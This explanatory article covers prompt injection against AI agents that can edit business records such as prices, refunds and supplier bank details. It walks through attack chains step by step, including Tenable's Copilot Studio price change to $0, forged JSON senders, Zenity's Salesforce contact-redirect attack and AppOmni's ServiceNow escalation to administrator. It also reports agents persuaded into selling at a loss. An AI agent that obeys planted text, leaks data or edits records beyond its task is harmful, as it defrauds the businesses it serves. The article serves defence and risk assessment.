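# Prompt injection against AI agents that can edit business data

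## How AI agents come to edit company records

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model act against the wishes of those it works for. When the model can only display answers, the worst result is a bad answer. But many companies now connect these models to their databases of prices, orders, customer records and supplier details, and some let the models change the data. A successful injection can then leave a false price or bank account in the company's records, where staff and other software will treat it as correct.

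An online shop might have 12,000 kitchen products in its catalogue. Suppliers email it new price lists and notices of discontinued lines. Customers leave reviews, sometimes pointing out that a listing gives the wrong size or voltage. Clerks used to read all this and correct the catalogue by hand, but the shop now uses an AI agent that starts up whenever an email or review arrives and edits the catalogue itself.

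### From a language model to an edit

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text. An agent combines a language model with software that acts on the model's output. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requires only that an agent be an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires that the system perceive its surroundings, keep track of its work between steps, and carry out plans as a sequence of actions. The shop's agent meets both definitions because it reads a price list, remembers its place, and works through the products one at a time.

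What turns text into an effect is the tool call, a structured request by which an agent makes another program act, such as "update record 812, price 19.99". One supplier email becomes one edit roughly like this:

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. It contains the shop's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the text of the email.
2. The model continues that text with a request to look up the supplier's products. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt.
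3. The software calls the model again, and this time the output is a request to set a new price on record 812.
4. The software passes the request to the catalogue, which overwrites the old price. The loop continues until the model produces no more requests.

The model never touches the database. It writes a line of text, and ordinary software carries it out.

A connector is a program that links an agent to a company system and gives it tools for using that system. Since November 2024, many connectors have followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program, the MCP server, presents a system's functions to any agent in a common format. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) sorts the tools on these servers into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something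 outside the agent. The shop's agent needs perception tools for the mailbox and the reviews, and at least one action tool for the catalogue. Microsoft describes a similar finance agent in a 2026 post on attacks. It uses one MCP server for the company's master list of approved vendors, a connector to Outlook for the vendors' emails, and an outside firm's MCP server that checks bank details.

The vendor list and the shop's catalogue are both systems of record, meaning databases that a company treats as the authoritative source for a fact. The shop's website displays whatever price the catalogue holds for a kettle, such as 19.99, without checking whether it is sensible. Edit rights are permission for an agent to create, change or delete records in a company system. They can be broad or narrow. Field-level permissions, for instance, could let the shop's agent rewrite descriptions but not prices.

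### Whose permissions the agent uses

When an edit arrives, the catalogue does not examine the email that led to it. It checks which account sent the request and what that account may do. So the number of records an injection can reach depends heavily on whose account the agent uses. It can have an account of its own, borrow the account of the person who built it, or act under the account of whoever is using it at the moment. In the shop the difference might look like this:

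| Account the agent uses | What it can edit | Works with nobody signed in |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, with rights to the catalogue only | 12,000 products | Yes |
| Its creator's (the manager who runs the online shop) | 12,000 products, all orders, all customer and supplier records | Yes |
| The current user's (a clerk in charge of kettles) | 300 kettles | No |

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets an agent use either its creator's sign-in or the user's, and Microsoft enables both options by default. The company warns that with the creator's credentials, a user may be able to do things that only the creator's account permits. Its guidance for people who build tools recommends the creator's sign-in for low-risk uses, such as finding the support phone number for a postal code, and the user's sign-in when the agent works on the user's behalf. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft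 Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust, calls the creator's credentials the default, but Microsoft's documentation lists both options as on. He is right that an agent using its creator's credentials has its creator's access, and the people who send it messages often have far less.

The user's sign-in is probably the safe choice for an agent that helps a clerk at a desk, but it does not suit the shop's agent. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks creators' credentials, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. An agent that starts when an email arrives must therefore run on a stored account, either its own or its creator's. Even where it works, the user's sign-in limits what an injection can reach but does not prevent one. In Microsoft's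 example attack on a finance agent, the database query ran with the permissions of the analyst who had asked an innocent question, and the agent still passed a summary of unpaid invoices to the attacker.

Companies have not settled on one kind of identity for agents to use when they access company systems. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 52% said their agents used an application's identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. Asked what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% chose the agent's own permissions, while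 23% chose the permissions of the human who made the request and 16% did not know. Most respondents (74%) agreed that agents often get more access than their tasks need, though most of those agreed only "somewhat".

Running an agent on a person's account adds risk because people hold many permissions they never use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), again vendor research, found that 2.4 million users of business applications used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The manager in the shop may have had the right to reprice the whole catalogue for years without using it. An agent on the manager's account can use it the first time some text leads the model to issue the command.

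### Why planted text can steer the agent

An injection is direct if the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect if the attacker plants it in content the agent reads. The shop's agent has no chat window for outsiders, so indirect injection is the one that matters there. It can arrive in a supplier's email, in a review from anyone with a customer account, or, less obviously, through a connector. In Microsoft's finance example, the attacker's text was in the description of a tool on the outside firm's MCP server, which the model received as part of its prompt. An injection can also tamper with the agent's assigned task, for example by leaving it to enter prices as usual but changing the price it enters (task tampering).

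The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 blog post. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in a paper on applications that feed retrieved content to language models.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and the comparison misleads people. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database engine then never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

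A language model's prompt has no such blanks. The shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the supplier's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it in the same way to compute a likely next token. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this his central argument in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can put markers around the email, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or screen incoming text for signs of an attack. In his view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make. They can make an attack harder but do not rule it out, and he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

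Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, would not protect the shop from a false price. Even if its connector uses them throughout, the price arrives as a well-formed number in the right field of the right record, so the database accepts it.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The supplier has no login to the catalogue, but the agent does, and the supplier can write to the agent. Designers of such systems should therefore assume that, at worst, an injection could do anything an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, though any given attempt may fail.

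He also passes on a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is good but awkward for the shop. A stranger who writes a review has no right to edit the catalogue, so an agent reading that review should have none either, but the agent's whole job is to read what outsiders write and edit the catalogue accordingly.

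### How common edit rights are

None of the 2026 figures directly measures how many companies have agents that can edit a system of record. Each measures something close to that, and many come from firms that sell products for securing AI agents.

Surveys show that AI agents have wide access to company systems, but don't distinguish permission to read data from permission to edit it. In the Aembit-funded survey, 56% of respondents had agents that interact with internal applications or their APIs, and 49% had agents working in online software the company rents. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reports a survey by the identity vendor Saviynt in which 71% of organisations used AI tools with access to core systems such as Salesforce. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026),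 commissioned by another vendor, Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions.

*AI Tools Are Provided Full Enterprise Access* (Sutherland, 2026) summarises a report on live systems by Opsin, a vendor of agent governance software. Employees without an engineering background built 67% of the agents that Opsin examined. Among agents that companies had set up with more than default access, 60% had "allow-all" access instead of the permissions their task required. According to AlgeriaTech, the data covers eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. The 60% figure excludes agents with only default access, and "allow-all" access to a read-only tool would not let an agent edit records.

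Stein's study, which doesn't promote a product, examines what 177,436 tools on public MCP servers let agents do. Action tools, the ones that change things, make up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures are only indirect evidence that agents edit shop catalogues. Downloads measure installation rather than use, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. "Action" also includes editing a file or clicking a mouse. Software development and IT account for 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service, the group that contains the e-commerce tools, account for 5%. However, the data could also understate catalogue editing because they exclude private connectors inside companies. Much of the growth in action tools came from general tools that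 operate a browser or a whole computer. With one of those, an agent can open the catalogue's administration page in a signed-in session and edit it as a clerk would, without a catalogue connector.

Anthropic, which sells AI models, used its own model, Claude, to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software made through its public interface. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as an upper bound because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and e-commerce, sales, finance and customer service each made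 up no more than a few per cent.

Only 0.8% of actions in that study appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, but this figure is a limited measure of the risk to business records. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A false price would probably count as reversible because someone can restore the old one, even if customers have already bought at the false price. The figure is also based on calls rather than records, and one call can change thousands of prices where a connector offers bulk updates.

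## How planted text becomes a changed record

A stranger's review or email must pass through four steps to put a false price in the shop's catalogue. The shop set up all four deliberately, because genuine reviews and price lists go through the same steps.

### Four steps from a review to a record

The text enters the company through a channel that outsiders can use. The shop has two, its mailbox and its review page. Other companies have agents that read support tickets, invoices or web pages. Text fields in a company's own database are easier to overlook. A checkout page may have a box for delivery notes, and whatever customers type there goes into the order record. When an agent looks up the order three weeks later, it reads the note along with the address and the total. Because the note now comes from an internal system, a designer who thinks of outside content as emails and web pages may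 treat it as safe.

The agent then retrieves the text. In the shop, every incoming email and review starts the agent, so it is certain to retrieve the text. An agent that looks up records only when a clerk asks may never retrieve the planted one. The attacker can improve the odds by planting the text in many places, or in one place that many agents read. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report on safety tests published with the model, Anthropic warns that a single planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

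Next, the model produces a tool call. This step depends heavily on chance, so the same planted text may cause a false edit in one run and none in the next.

Finally, the system of record accepts the call, because it is a well-formed request from an account with edit rights.

### Tenable's free trip

The security company Tenable built a small version of this chain in Copilot Studio. Its December blog post, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), describes an AI travel agent that handled bookings by chat without staff involvement. The agent had three actions for working with reservations stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. "Create item" logged a new reservation, "Get item" fetched one so that the agent could send the customer a summary, and "Update item" changed one, for instance when a customer wanted different dates or an extra guest. The agent also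 had a knowledge base with the prices of extras such as a spa day or a private tour. Tenable filled the SharePoint file with invented customers and card numbers, and gave the agent restrictive instructions meant to make it behave responsibly.

At first, the agent followed its instructions and refused to tell the researchers which tools it had. When they rephrased the request to look like part of those instructions, the agent listed every action it could perform.

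The researchers got other customers' data just by asking for it. Tenable had chosen the action "get item" over the similar "get items" so that customers could view only one reservation at a time. But when the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called "get item" several times and returned all three, including the card details. The researchers had picked the numbers at random, and nothing stopped a customer from requesting someone else's booking.

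Tenable intended the agent's "update item" action for changing details such as dates and guest numbers, but the permission also covered the price field. A typed request led the agent to use the action to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

This was a direct injection. The researchers typed their text into the agent's chat, so entry and retrieval happened at once. The other two steps were the same as they would be in the shop. Tenable had written its restrictions into the agent's prompt, where the model processed them as more text alongside the attacker's. SharePoint could have enforced a restriction on the price field, but it had none.

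The demonstration has limits as evidence. Tenable ran it on dummy data in its own research environment, and its post promotes a product it sells for securing AI systems. The post describes attempts that worked and gives no success rate, so it shows that the whole chain can run in a commercial product any office worker can use, but not how often it would. The attacker could also talk to the agent, see its answers and try again, which is easier than planting text in a review and waiting.

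### An instruction that replaces the task

The content of the planted text depends on how the attacker wants to influence the tool call. The crudest method is an instruction. A review could begin with a sentence or two about the kettle, then tell the agent to set all prices to 0.01. The shop started the agent to check whether the review reported a mistake in the listing. If the injection works, the agent instead sends price updates for record 1, record 2 and so on through the catalogue, or makes a single call to update all 12,000 if the connector has a bulk function.

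Such an attack can do enormous damage, but it also has many noticeable signs. Reviews don't normally contain commands to software, and checking a listing for mistakes doesn't normally involve changing prices across the catalogue. Developers have trained models and built filters to detect signs like these, and have made a lot of progress.

### A false figure inside the task

Task tampering is much harder for such defences to stop. Suppose the shop's agent has to enter suppliers' new wholesale costs and add a markup of 40%. The kettle costs the shop 14.28, so it sells for 19.99. An impostor sends a price list in the supplier's usual layout, with the kettle at 1.43. The agent enters the cost and adds the markup, as the shop asked, and the kettle goes on sale for 2.00.

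*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, counts planted content as an attack when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one of its cases, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's order record authorises only $899.99. On this definition, a price list from someone impersonating a supplier is an injection, because the impostor has no authority over what the supplier charges. If the real supplier sends a false figure for its own wholesale cost, the catalogue ends up just as wrong, but the false figure is misinformation, and catching it takes independent evidence such as last month's invoice.

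Verifying that an email really came from the supplier stops an impostor but not a dishonest supplier. A verified supplier also has authority over only some decisions. It may set its own wholesale price, but it has no right to decide that the shop has cut its markup to 5% or that a rival's toaster has been discontinued, even if it puts those claims in its price list.

One well-known defence is to have a separate model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text and pass back only an answer of a fixed type, such as a number or an email address. This works against planted commands, but a false value of the expected type, such as a wrong price, still gets through. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls this "value injection" and includes tasks built to get past such a filter. In 28 tasks in the email program Thunderbird, the false value is a sender or recipient that closely resembles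 the real one. In ten tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, a lookalike account tries to swap in a different value, such as another username for a teammate.

### Forged senders and record numbers

The shop could respond with a rule that the agent must ignore price changes in emails unless they come from the purchasing manager. The agent can apply this rule because its software gives the model more than the text outsiders write. Each email comes with a sender's address, supplied by the mail system, and each catalogue entry comes with a record number. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an outsider can forge both the address and the record number.

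The forgery exploits how agents present data to the model. The software combines a batch of emails into one long text, often in a format called JSON, where punctuation separates the sender's address from the body and one email from the next. The attacker sends an email whose body imitates this punctuation, so that part of it looks like a second email from the purchasing manager. The mail system has recorded only one email, from the attacker, but the model may treat the fake one as real. If it does, the agent follows the shop's rule and sets record 812 to the price in the fake email.

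A forged record number makes an agent apply the correct action to the wrong record. For example, planted text that looks like a catalogue entry might pair the name of a discontinued toaster with 812, the kettle's record number. An agent told to remove the toaster would then send a call to delete record 812, which would delete the kettle instead.

A forged sender may produce what looks like the same result as task tampering, and in both cases the agent keeps working on its assigned task. The two attacks differ in whose statements the model's output relies on. In the price list example, the false cost is in the email's content, and a careful agent could still check it against other sources. When the sender is forged, the fact the agent would use for checking is false.

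SQL injection also relies on false punctuation, and one traditional remedy is escaping, in which a program marks a visitor's quotation marks so that the database reads them as ordinary characters. Escaping does not reliably help against prompt injection, because a language model computes what is likely instead of following exact rules as a database does, and an escaped quotation mark still looks a lot like a quotation mark. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forgeries with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, and forgeries with dollar signs in their place, which no program would accept as valid, succeeded 38.8% of the time. Across the models tested, complete fake entries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, and incomplete ones with only a few stray fields succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%.

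Those figures come from a simple test in which the model had to answer questions about some data, such as who wrote the first comment. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all six were vulnerable. When the attacker planted a fake button in text representing a web page, the attack's success rate ranged from 33.3% to 100%.

They also tested a complete agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, banking and travel bookings. Without any added defence, 935 existing attacks that used planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while their 108 forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller against a determined attacker, because the instruction attacks were a fixed, published set. Anthropic warns in its system card that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to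 new ones.

The usual filters did little to stop the forgeries. One that screens incoming text flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 forgeries. Another, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 because the actions did match the request. Attaching random codes to field names cut the success rate to 28.7%, since an outsider can't copy the codes. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it had to add up.

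Only one defence, the strictest version of CaMeL, stopped every forgery. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks that source before the agent acts. With this version, the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defence.

The attack also worked on products that people use. Choi and colleagues asked three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. One review contained a fake "Read More" button with the same identifier as the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that tried to read more bought the product. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because it labels page elements with random codes that the attacker can't predict. Three coding assistants tried to run a command from a public comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. Most of these tools ask the user for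 approval first, but the request either didn't identify the button or gave the forged facts as the reason for the step.

An attacker needs to know how the agent lays out its data. This is easy to learn for agents that use public connectors, because anyone can run the connector and look. A private connector like the one the shop might commission would offer more protection, but perhaps not much more, because the models accepted forged data with inexact punctuation. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix. The Hacker News also found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research. The newest model in the study dates from December 2025, and the later models in the next section may do better or worse on forged data.

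### How often injections succeed

The published attack success rates for current models mostly cover planted instructions. Anthropic's system card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the results of a tool call, and OpenAI's main outside test measures whether planted instructions can redirect an agent. The figures below are therefore a poor guide to task tampering and forged data, which don't need an instruction. They also come from test environments, so they don't measure the chance that someone will breach a particular company.

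A single prompt injection attempt now has a low success rate. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find attacks on AI agents, then turned the results into a benchmark with model developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. Anthropic used 1,130 of those attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. One attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested Sol with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Indirect attacks, the relevant kind for a shop whose agent reads strangers' emails, succeeded 3.77% of the time, and direct attacks about 0.05%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

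OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its newer model, Astra, resists 99.79% of such indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The attacks' success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a smaller factor, from 27.0% to 8.5% over 15 attempts. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so it isn't surprising that they do best against it.

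Sending an email costs nothing, so a rate for one attempt is not much comfort. Gray Swan's benchmark therefore also estimates the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios:

| Model | Attacks used | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130, reported July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | same | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | same | 16.5% |
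| GPT-5.6 Sol | same | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | same | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810, reported September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | same | 8.5% |

Sol appears twice, at 20.0% and 27.0%, because OpenAI used a larger set with attacks from a later round of the competition. So Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is four times easier to attack. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include some.

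Vulnerability rankings can reverse from one test to another, so a company choosing a model for its agent shouldn't rely on a single published number. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Luna was the most vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks, at 43.9%, and Sol the least. The order was reversed in OpenAI's indirect tests with GPT-Red, where Luna was the least vulnerable, at 2.94%, and Sol the most.

If 15 attempts on Sol were independent, each with a 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would succeed at least once. The measured figure is 20.0%, which suggests successes cluster in certain scenarios, while nearly all attempts fail in others. The shop could therefore see a low average success rate even if one kind of email works repeatedly.

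Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Anthropic's Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Both companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the tracker found such models generally easier to manipulate. A shop that runs one on its own servers to save money or keep its data private could face far more risk than the figures for Claude or Gemini suggest.

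Even the best models are vulnerable. The security vendor PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which covers long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor also claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

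All of the rates above, apart from those for GPT-Red, come from collections of existing attacks. An adaptive attacker instead watches how the model responds and improves the attack. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in this way in three settings. For coding and computer use it relied on Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and for browsing it used attacks by professional testers. These are the results with the model's extended reasoning switched on:

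| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | With safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding, fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. Results in one setting don't carry over to another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% over 15 attempts, but 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded in the browser without safeguards.

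The safeguards in the browser test combined a filter on incoming text with a second model that blocks dangerous tool calls, and they stopped every attack in the test. These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds an agent on the same model may have to supply its own.

Anthropic considers these tests generous to the attacker, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. That reasoning is fair for an agent whose work outsiders can't see, but less so for the shop, which publishes its prices. An attacker still can't read the agent's instructions, but anyone who emails the shop a doctored price list can look up the kettle an hour later, see whether the price has changed, and adjust the next email.

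## Which records can be altered, and what harm each change does

The damage from a prompt injection depends on which field it changes. Customers and staff can see a false price on a shop's product, but most other records a business agent might edit are private. Outsiders can't see a supplier's bank account number, for example, and staff rarely look at it. A false value can therefore go unnoticed for an hour or for months. Some false values earn the attacker money, while others only hurt the shop.

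A false value can come from an injection, user persuasion, or plain error. In user persuasion, a customer openly asks an agent for something it has the authority to grant, such as a discount, and the agent agrees too easily. In plain error, the agent writes a wrong value when nobody is trying to mislead it. The altered record looks the same in each case, but evidence about one cause doesn't apply to the others. For example, a model that gives in to a customer's emotional appeal may still ignore a command hidden in a review.

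The line between persuasion and direct injection is blurry. Tenable's free trip counts as an injection because its travel agent was not supposed to negotiate prices, while the shopkeeping agents described below were supposed to deal with customers who haggled.

### Prices and discounts

A price that is too low benefits the buyer at the shop's expense. If a kettle that costs the shop 14.28 sells for 2.00, the shop loses 12.28 on each order. A competitor might prefer a price that is too high. At 199.90 the kettle stops selling, which attracts less attention than 500 orders overnight.

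Unauthorized discounts are harder to spot than changed prices. A code for 90% off, or a special rate on one customer's account, doesn't change the product page. The person who uses it has no reason to mention it, and staff may find it only when they look into why the shop's margins have fallen.

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a self-service store, including setting its prices, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, talked to customers through the office messaging service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*.

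Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase of the experiment, notes that employees had goaded the agent into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. They did this as customers asking for a better deal, without hiding any text.

Some of the cheap sales may have happened without a persuasive customer, since an agent that can't see its costs can price an item at a loss by mistake. In the second phase, Anthropic made sure that Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, to make sales below cost less likely. A second agent, which made custom merchandise, sold hats with the shop's brand name very cheaply, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why.

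For the second phase, Anthropic also moved to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and told its agent, Claudius, to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic noticed that its employees had tired of pressing for discounts, however, so the improvement doesn't show that the agent had become hard to persuade.

Anthropic then tested both versions of the setup on new customers, reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Joe Wilkins reports in the online magazine Futurism that the newsroom's agent eventually offered everything in the machine for free, and that the team stopped the test after three weeks. The reporters knew it was a test and were trying to break it, so the result is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would try. It does show that an agent with full control of prices can be persuaded to make every product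 free at once, without any hidden text.

### Refunds

A refund sends money straight to the person who asked for it. If the customer also keeps the item, the shop loses the goods as well. An attacker can also inflate a genuine claim, as the buyer did by about $175 in the Amazon benchmark's dispute case. Someone who checked only that the order existed and that a refund was due would miss this.

False refunds are harder to notice than altered prices because each one refers to a real order and a shop expects to pay some refunds every day. Comparing refunds with returned goods and original payments would catch many false ones, but typically after the shop has paid them.

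Project Vend's second phase shows how losses can move from one kind of record to another. To stop Claudius from handing out discounts, Anthropic gave it a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both give up the revenue entirely, while a discounted sale still brings in something.

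The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers' payments but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. No injection was involved, but if the kitchen shop locks the price field and leaves refunds open, an attacker or a pushy customer can likewise ask for a refund.

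### Stock levels

A false stock figure causes harm through the decisions based on it. Setting the kettle's stock to zero takes it off sale, which helps a competitor. A figure that is too low but above zero can trigger a reorder, which helps the kettle's supplier, whose emails the agent reads. If the figure is too high, the shop sells kettles it doesn't have and must cancel the orders.

Understated stock could go unnoticed for a long time, until someone counts the shelf, because customers who see a kettle listed as sold out rarely complain and instead buy one elsewhere. This is inferred from how shops use stock figures, since neither the researchers nor the attackers discussed below altered one.

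### Supplier bank details

Changing a supplier's bank details is probably the most profitable edit for an outsider. Suppose the shop owes its kettle supplier 40,000. If the account number on the supplier's record belongs to an attacker, the shop's ordinary payment run sends the money there, with the correct supplier name, amount and invoice number. Fraudsters have long tricked clerks into making this change by sending an email that appears to come from a supplier and announces a new account. The same email might work on an agent that reads suppliers' emails and can edit their records.

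A change to a supplier's bank account number is hard to spot. It affects one field in one record, so it won't trigger an alarm for unusual numbers of edits, and the new number looks much like any other valid account number. The supplier will probably notice first, when the payment is late.

A rule that accepts new bank details only from the supplier's known address would help, but an attacker may be able to forge the sender, as Choi and colleagues did. The attacker also has to know which supplier to impersonate. In Microsoft's example attack, the finance agent leaked a summary of unpaid invoices, from which a fraudster could learn whom the company is about to pay and how much.

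### Customer contact details

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* demonstrates an injection that alters records in bulk. It targets Einstein, the AI assistant in Salesforce, where companies keep their customers' details and support requests. Einstein could not change records by default, so the researchers assumed that a company had added Salesforce's ready-made action for updating a customer's contact details, which takes two clicks to add.

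Salesforce had put an obstacle in their way. Einstein displayed the result of a tool call directly on the employee's screen instead of passing it back to the model. But the researchers found that the result stayed in the conversation, and the model used it when the employee asked a follow-up question. Their attack made use of this:

1. The attacker submits four support requests through a public web form that requires no login. The model sees only the subject line of each request, which can hold at most 255 characters, so the researchers spread their text over four of them.
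2. An employee asks Einstein for the open requests. Einstein shows only the first three on the screen, but the others enter the conversation too, so the planted ones can stay out of sight.
3. The employee asks what the first request is about. The planted text, which poses as company policy, turns that question into an order to change contact details.
4. Einstein looks up the customers' record numbers and calls the update action repeatedly, which replaces their contact details with an address of the attacker's choice.

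The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an attack in which Salesforce's Einstein replaced every customer's email address with one at a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address had the original encoded inside it, so the attacker would receive every message the company sent and know whom it was for. Those messages might include order details or password reset links.

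How soon the company notices depends on what the attacker does with the messages. Customers who receive nothing will start asking why, but if the attacker forwards each message to the right customer, the redirection could go unnoticed for much longer.

Zenity sells security for AI agents, and it gives no success rate for the attack. The attack works only if a company has added a write action and an employee asks the expected question. Neither condition is hard to meet, since the planted requests can stay in the system until somebody asks. Salesforce told Zenity's researchers that it already knew about the problem and gave no date for a fix. The attack still worked when Zenity published its account in 2025.

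### User permissions

An attacker can do more harm by giving their own account administrator rights than by changing a price, because they can then change whatever they like without having to trick a model again.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni did this in a test of ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for internal support tickets. By default, ServiceNow's agents can find each other and pass along tasks they can't finish alone. Agents that a company deploys in the same place automatically join the same team, and each is visible to the others unless someone changes the setting.

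Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and categorizes tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of record. He then created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but not read other users' tickets, and used it to plant text in a ticket.

When the administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket, it called a more powerful agent. The two agents opened a ticket that the ordinary user was not allowed to read and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello's planted text led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

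The attack worked because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started them, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. The sorting agent could not edit the records itself, so a company that reviewed it in isolation would have judged it fairly harmless. In the shop, an agent that summarises reviews and has no edit rights would be just as dangerous if it could hand work to the agent that edits the catalogue.

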